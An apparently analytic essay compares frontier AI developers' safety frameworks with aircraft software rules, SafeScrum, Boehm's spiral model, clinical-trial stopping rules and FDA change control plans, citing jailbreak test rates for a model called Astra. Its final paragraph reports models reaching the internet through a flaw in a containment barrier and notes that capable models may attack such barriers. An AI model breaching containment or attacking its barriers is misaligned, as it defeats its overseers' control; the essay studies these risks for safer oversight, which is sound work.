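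Regulators do not use failure probabilities for every risk. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the agency began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982 to supplement engineering judgment, not replace it. It handles design and programming mistakes separately, through planned work to find and correct them. For some evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability because it could not determine the probability of the many situations that might arise.

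This precedent supports AI developers who use capability thresholds because they cannot estimate the probability of an attack. But in place of a probability estimate, the FAA sets specific requirements, while OpenAI's framework often relies on a judgment that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

A plan-driven method also depends heavily on the first analysis. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had rated a malfunction of this software as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would quickly recognize and counteract it. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI similarly underestimated a model and therefore did not monitor it.

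### How agile teams decide

A group of programmers published the Agile Manifesto in 2001. They preferred "responding to change over following a plan", but acknowledged that plans have value (reproduced in University of Southern California slides; USC, 2005).

In Scrum, a widely used agile method, a team keeps a prioritized list of things to build, called a backlog. It takes a few items from the top and finishes them in a sprint, a work period of a few weeks. The team then shows the working result to the customer and reorders the backlog based on what everyone has learned.

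This approach suits customers who cannot describe what they want. The software engineer Barry Boehm observed in *Spiral Development* (2000) that people asked to specify a screen layout tend to reply that they will know it when they see it. AI developers have a similar problem with capabilities, since they often learn what a model can do only by using it.

An agile team accepts that it will make mistakes and tries to keep them small. In DeMarco and Boehm's *The Agile Methods Fray*, software management writer Tom DeMarco describes agile methods as a trade-off between speed and risk. That trade-off suits an online shop that can restore yesterday's version within minutes, but not a project whose first mistake could kill thousands of people.

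The USC slides give a plus sign to most of the agile practices they list, including short increments and early testing. They give a minus sign to simple design, which means designing only for the current increment. This practice can be a problem when protecting a model's weights, because a developer that designed its security only for the model it was about to release would start too late on security for the next one.

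### Agile methods in safety-critical work

Some engineers have tried to bring agile methods into industries that require formal safety approval. *Safety standards and Scrum* (2013) found that safety standards were written for plan-driven projects, which handle changing requirements badly, and that Scrum was poorly suited to safety-critical software.

Researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and the university NTNU developed SafeScrum to deal with this. It adapts Scrum to standards such as IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic control systems that is common in factory automation. A project proceeds roughly as follows:

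1. Before programming starts, the team analyzes the hazards and writes the safety requirements.
2. It keeps separate backlogs for ordinary functions and safety requirements, and records which functions affect which requirements.
3. In each sprint, it builds and tests a small part of the system and adds to the safety evidence.
4. If someone proposes a change, the team analyzes its effect on safety before accepting it. A large enough change sends the team back to the hazard analysis.
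5. An independent assessor judges the finished system against the standard.

Hanssen, Stålhane and Myklebust later wrote a book about the method, *SafeScrum*. *Agile practices when developing safety systems*, by Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane, assesses 50 agile practices and describes what a team must add or adapt to satisfy standards such as IEC 61508. In 2020 and 2021, SINTEF began extending the approach to security and to DevOps, in which the same organization develops, runs and frequently updates its software.

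Research on such projects is encouraging but limited. *Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development* (Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues, 2018) draws on 34 papers selected from a search of the literature from 2001 to 2017, and on a workshop with experts from six large Swedish companies. The table shows how many papers reported each of the most common benefits and challenges.

| Benefits | Papers | Challenges | Papers |
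| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better involvement of the people concerned | 5 | Heavy demand for documents | 9 |
| Lower costs | 5 | Difficulty of planning in advance | 9 |
| Better quality | 4 | Standards that encourage a fixed sequence of stages | 6 |
| Stronger safety culture | 3 | Lack of trust in agile methods | 5 |

Papers from 2006 to 2010 were very positive about agile methods, while later ones discussed more difficulties. For example, teams struggled to decide how much hazard analysis they needed before the first sprint. Each later change also required more testing and careful records of what each version contained.

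These counts show what authors discussed, not how often a benefit occurred or how large it was. Kasauli and colleagues did not set out to compare methods, and many of the papers were short. Their study therefore can't show that systems built this way have fewer accidents than plan-driven ones.

*An Exploratory Study on Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) followed a student project at the University of Stuttgart that used S-Scrum, which adds a safety analysis method to Scrum. S-Scrum helped the students ensure the safety of each release but made the process less agile. They had trouble setting priorities, finding time for planning and deciding when they had met a safety requirement. After the researchers added safety experts, regular safety meetings and a planning meeting before each sprint, both safety and agility improved. A single student project is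 weak evidence about an aircraft maker or an AI company, but it suggests that a team can regain some of the speed it loses to safety work by organizing that work better.

### Choosing between plans and agility

Boehm and Richard Turner proposed five factors for deciding how much of each approach a project needs. The table shows the approximate range of each factor. Boehm and Turner were writing about ordinary software projects, so the position of frontier AI in the last column is inferred from evidence about AI developers.

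| Factor | Favors agile methods | Favors plans | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | About 3 people | About 300 people | Plans: large organizations build the models |
| Criticality | A defect causes inconvenience | A defect costs many lives | Plans: the frameworks address thousands of deaths |
| Dynamism | About half the requirements change each month | About 1 percent change each month | Agile: new abilities and attacks appear between releases |
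| Personnel | Many highly skilled staff | Fewer highly skilled staff | Agile: developers employ many leading researchers |
| Culture | People work well with freedom | People work well with clear procedures | Probably agile: most developers grew out of research |

Frontier AI's criticality (the harm a failure could cause) favors plan-driven methods, while its dynamism (how quickly requirements change) favors agile ones. A developer cannot choose between them by counting how many factors favor each, because having skilled and flexible staff does not make thousands of deaths more acceptable.

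For mixed cases, Boehm and Turner suggest putting the parts of the system that change quickly behind a stable design and using agile methods only for those parts. An aircraft maker, for example, can isolate the passengers' entertainment system from the flight controls. But a language model uses the same weights to explain a school biology lesson and a dangerous laboratory procedure, so its developer can't isolate the dangerous part and build it to a higher standard.

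The developer can still use different methods for different parts of the work around the model. It could apply strict procedures to the release rules and the computers that hold the model, while revising its tests and filters every few weeks.

### Boehm's spiral model

Boehm (1988) had earlier proposed letting the method change during a project. *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* described development as a series of cycles. In each cycle, the team states its goals and constraints, compares ways to meet them, and looks for the greatest risks. It then reduces those risks, builds the next part and plans the following cycle. The cycle ends with a review in which the main people and organizations concerned decide whether to commit to the next one.

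The remaining risks determine how the team works. If nobody knows what users need, the team builds another prototype. If the needs are clear but the parts must fit together exactly, it writes a full specification first.

Boehm's 2000 report gives an example of how expensive an early commitment can be. In the early 1980s, the engineering company TRW agreed to build an information system that would respond in less than one second. After writing 2,000 pages of requirements, its engineers found that this speed would require a custom design costing nearly $100 million. A prototype then showed that a four-second response time, which a $30 million system could provide, would satisfy users 90 percent of the time.

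Boehm concluded that a team should specify something precisely if vagueness would be risky, and leave it open if precision would be risky. By this rule, Anthropic was right to drop the sixfold margin from its first policy, since nobody could measure it with confidence. But OpenAI should have specified its Critical safeguards before August 2026, because leaving them open meant choosing them while a finished model awaited release.

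The spiral model also uses risk to decide when to stop testing. Boehm defines risk exposure as the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. More testing reduces the expected loss from defects but increases the expected loss from reaching the market late. A company should stop testing when the sum of the two is lowest.

In an invented example, testing for *t* weeks leaves an expected loss of 16/*t* from defects and *t* from delay:

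- Two weeks: 8 + 2 = 10
- Four weeks: 4 + 4 = 8
- Eight weeks: 2 + 8 = 10

Four weeks of testing is best for the company, but Boehm's calculation counts only lost profits. If a defect would harm the public ten times as much as the company, the total becomes 160/*t* + *t*, which is lowest at about 13 weeks. A developer who followed Boehm's method perfectly could therefore test for less than a third of the time that would be best for everyone.

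*The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model*, a later development of the idea, places a commitment review before each new phase, where independent experts review the evidence and any shortfall in it counts as a risk. This is close to the "cannot rule out" rule, under which missing evidence also counts against going ahead.

Boehm warned about processes that look like the spiral model but omit something essential. One has "impeccable spiral plans with no commitment to managing the risks identified". An AI developer would fit this description if it published a thorough report on a serious risk and then released the model unchanged. Another such process leaves out important stakeholders. People who would suffer from an engineered pandemic have no part in AI companies' reviews, although a government could represent them.

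Boehm also compared the spiral model to stud poker, in which a player can bet a few chips, see another card and then decide whether to continue. Releasing an AI model to a small group first is a similar bet, but it provides useful information only if the developer waits long enough to see how people use the model. OpenAI planned to open Astra to paying customers within days of its first limited release, which left little time to notice slow or well-hidden misuse.

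### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers often have to decide whether to stop a trial before all the results are in. If a drug clearly works, patients in the comparison group should receive it. But researchers who check the results repeatedly have more chances to be misled by luck.

Suppose a trial compares a useless drug with a placebo. Researchers divide the difference between the two groups by its standard error to get a *z* value. At the usual 5 percent level, they conclude that the drug has an effect if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance in 5 percent of such trials.

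If the researchers look at the results halfway through and again at the end, they have two chances of a false alarm. If each look used separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 9.75 percent. The true figure is about 8 percent because the final results include the data from the first look, which makes the two results related.

To keep the total at 5 percent, researchers set stricter boundaries before the trial begins. One common choice, the O'Brien–Fleming design, uses these values for two equally spaced looks:

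| Look | Boundary for *z* | Chance of crossing it if the drug is useless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halfway | 2.80 | About 0.5% |
| End | 1.98 | About 4.8% |

The two chances add up to slightly more than 5 percent because some trials would cross both boundaries. A halfway result of 2.3 would look convincing by the usual standard, but under this rule the trial continues. The early look makes the final test only slightly stricter, with a boundary just above 1.96.

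In many large clinical trials, an independent data monitoring committee sees the interim results and recommends whether to continue. The sponsoring company usually does not see them, so it cannot adjust its plans to suit an early trend. The committee may also recommend stopping for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to recommend stopping for benefit.

An AI developer faces the same problem in reverse when it retests a dangerous model. For the public, the serious error is clearing a model that should have failed. Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing such a model, and the developer accepts the first favorable result. With three independent tests, the chance of clearing it is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14 percent. To keep the overall chance at 5 percent, each test would need an error rate of about 1.7 percent. Tests of the same model are seldom independent,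 so the real increase would usually be smaller.

OpenAI's advisory group can ask for more tests of a model's safeguards, but the company's framework has no rule for combining the results of repeated rounds. A developer could borrow from stopping rules by deciding beforehand how many rounds to run and counting the results of all of them. If it changed the safeguards after a failure, it would also need new attacks for the next round, because success against the old ones might show only that it had fixed those particular faults.

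### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Stopping rules govern a decision about one unchanging drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for products that change after approval, including medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again each time.

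For AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- A description of the planned changes
- A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results that a new version must achieve
- An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of lung disease in X-rays. The company's plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided each new version detects at least 90 percent of the cases in a reserved set of images and correctly clears at least 85 percent of healthy patients. A version that scored 92 and 87 percent could go into use, but one that scored 94 and 80 percent could not, even though it found more disease. If the company also wanted the software to look for broken ribs, it would probably have to submit a new application,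 because that would change the software's purpose.

The plan lets engineers improve the product quickly while the FDA keeps control of the conditions. The manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission to lower the 90 percent requirement, whereas an AI developer can change its framework without a regulator's permission.

A similar plan could work for small changes to a frontier model. A developer might get approval to update a filter or fine-tune a released model for customer service, as long as the new version refused as many dangerous requests as the old one and did no better on tests of dangerous capabilities. The plan would be much less useful for a new generation of models, because the developer can't describe the changes in advance. Astra's cyber abilities were so far beyond its predecessor's that a plan based on the older model would not have covered them.

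A general-purpose model also has no narrow intended use against which to judge a change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that stating the intended use is a key early step in established risk management, and that most AI standards predate general-purpose models.

### The approaches point by point

The procedures differ most in who controls the conditions. In the table, "frontier framework" describes the usual practice at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

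| | Aircraft software | SafeScrum | Clinical trial | Change control plan | Frontier framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is fixed beforehand | Objectives for each level of severity | Known hazards and safety requirements | Timing of looks and boundaries | Permitted changes, tests and passing scores | Capability thresholds and some safeguards |
| Who may change it | Standards bodies, subject to acceptance by regulators | The team, after analyzing the effect on safety | The sponsor, usually with outside review and before seeing results by group | The manufacturer, generally with new FDA authorization | The developer |
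| Evidence needed | All objectives for the level | Tests in each sprint and proof of meeting the standard | A result beyond the boundary, weighed with other evidence | Passing scores on the agreed tests | Tests and expert judgment, often without published passing scores |
| Who approves | Aviation authority | Independent assessor | Committee advises, sponsor decides on stopping; regulator approves the drug | FDA approves the plan, manufacturer applies it | The developer's executives or an internal body |
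| Can a release be undone? | Authorities can ground aircraft | Often, through an update or recall | Doctors can stop treatment, but some effects remain | Usually, by restoring an earlier version | Yes for access to a hosted model, no for published weights |

Part of the comparison with safety standards comes from Feakins and colleagues, who liken Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels to safety integrity levels, which engineers use to specify how reliably a protective function must work. The comparisons of frontier frameworks with SafeScrum, clinical trials and change control plans are inferences from how each procedure works, and do not come from the FDA or the developers' frameworks.

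Safety integrity levels are more precise than the AI levels. In IEC 61508, a protective function that is rarely needed must fail less than once in 10 demands at the lowest level, and less than once in 10,000 at the highest. Engineers assess the risk, then choose the level that reduces it enough. Feakins and colleagues note that industry standards usually support these levels, whereas AI developers define their own. They also acknowledge that safety engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels, so copying the numbers would not settle how to make AI safe.

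A developer should settle more before a release that it cannot undo. If users of a hosted model find a minor fault, the developer can correct it in the next version, as an agile team would. It cannot correct copies of weights it has already published, and withdrawing a hosted model does not take back instructions that a user has already copied. A developer therefore has reason to demand more complete evidence before publishing weights, or before releasing a model that could help someone make pandemic weapons, than before changing how a model formats a spreadsheet.

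### Where the comparisons fail

Misuse of AI differs from most aircraft failures because someone is trying to cause it. The FAA's guidance on system safety includes lightning and bird strikes among external events but excludes sabotage. Attackers search for the weakest point and tell each other what they find. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of jailbreak attempts. That rate falls within the range for IEC 61508's lowest integrity level, but the match is almost no evidence about Astra's safety, because the range assumes that a function is seldom needed and that nobody chooses the demands to make it fail.

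Aircraft engineers can assign a system to Level A before they build it and apply the strictest procedures from the start. An AI developer, however, may discover only after training a model that it needs the strictest safeguards. Forecasts help, but if a forecast is too low, the early work gets too little protection, and the developer can't redo it more carefully without training the model again.

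Tests that work for ordinary programs do not work well for language models either. Aircraft engineers can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, but a language model's abilities lie in billions of weights that nobody wrote individually. The model runs much the same short program on every prompt, so one harmless question can run nearly every line without revealing whether the model could design a weapon.

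Clinical trials can measure the outcome that matters, or something close to it, such as how many patients recover. AI developers have to rely on substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work. A strict statistical boundary would control errors caused by chance in the answers but could not correct a poor choice of questions. Trial participants have also agreed to take part, whereas a model's release could harm people who never use it.

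AI developers have a better excuse for some of these differences than for others. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues distinguish problems on which experts lack a technical consensus, problems where practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where companies fail to apply accepted methods. By that distinction, developers cannot yet be blamed for lacking a perfect test of automated research. They have a weaker excuse for letting the same executives propose a rule, interpret it and approve a release under it, because other industries have long separated some of these tasks.

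Developers could also apply existing engineering standards to the parts of their systems that are largely ordinary software and hardware, such as network barriers, account controls and the mechanism that pauses a training run. Engineers can specify what these parts must do, set the level of rigor they require and have an independent assessor check them before a powerful model runs behind them. Since a capable model may attack the barriers, the assessor would need to use security standards as well as safety standards. In July 2026, OpenAI's models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in such a barrier. It is unclear whether a stricter process would have found the flaw.
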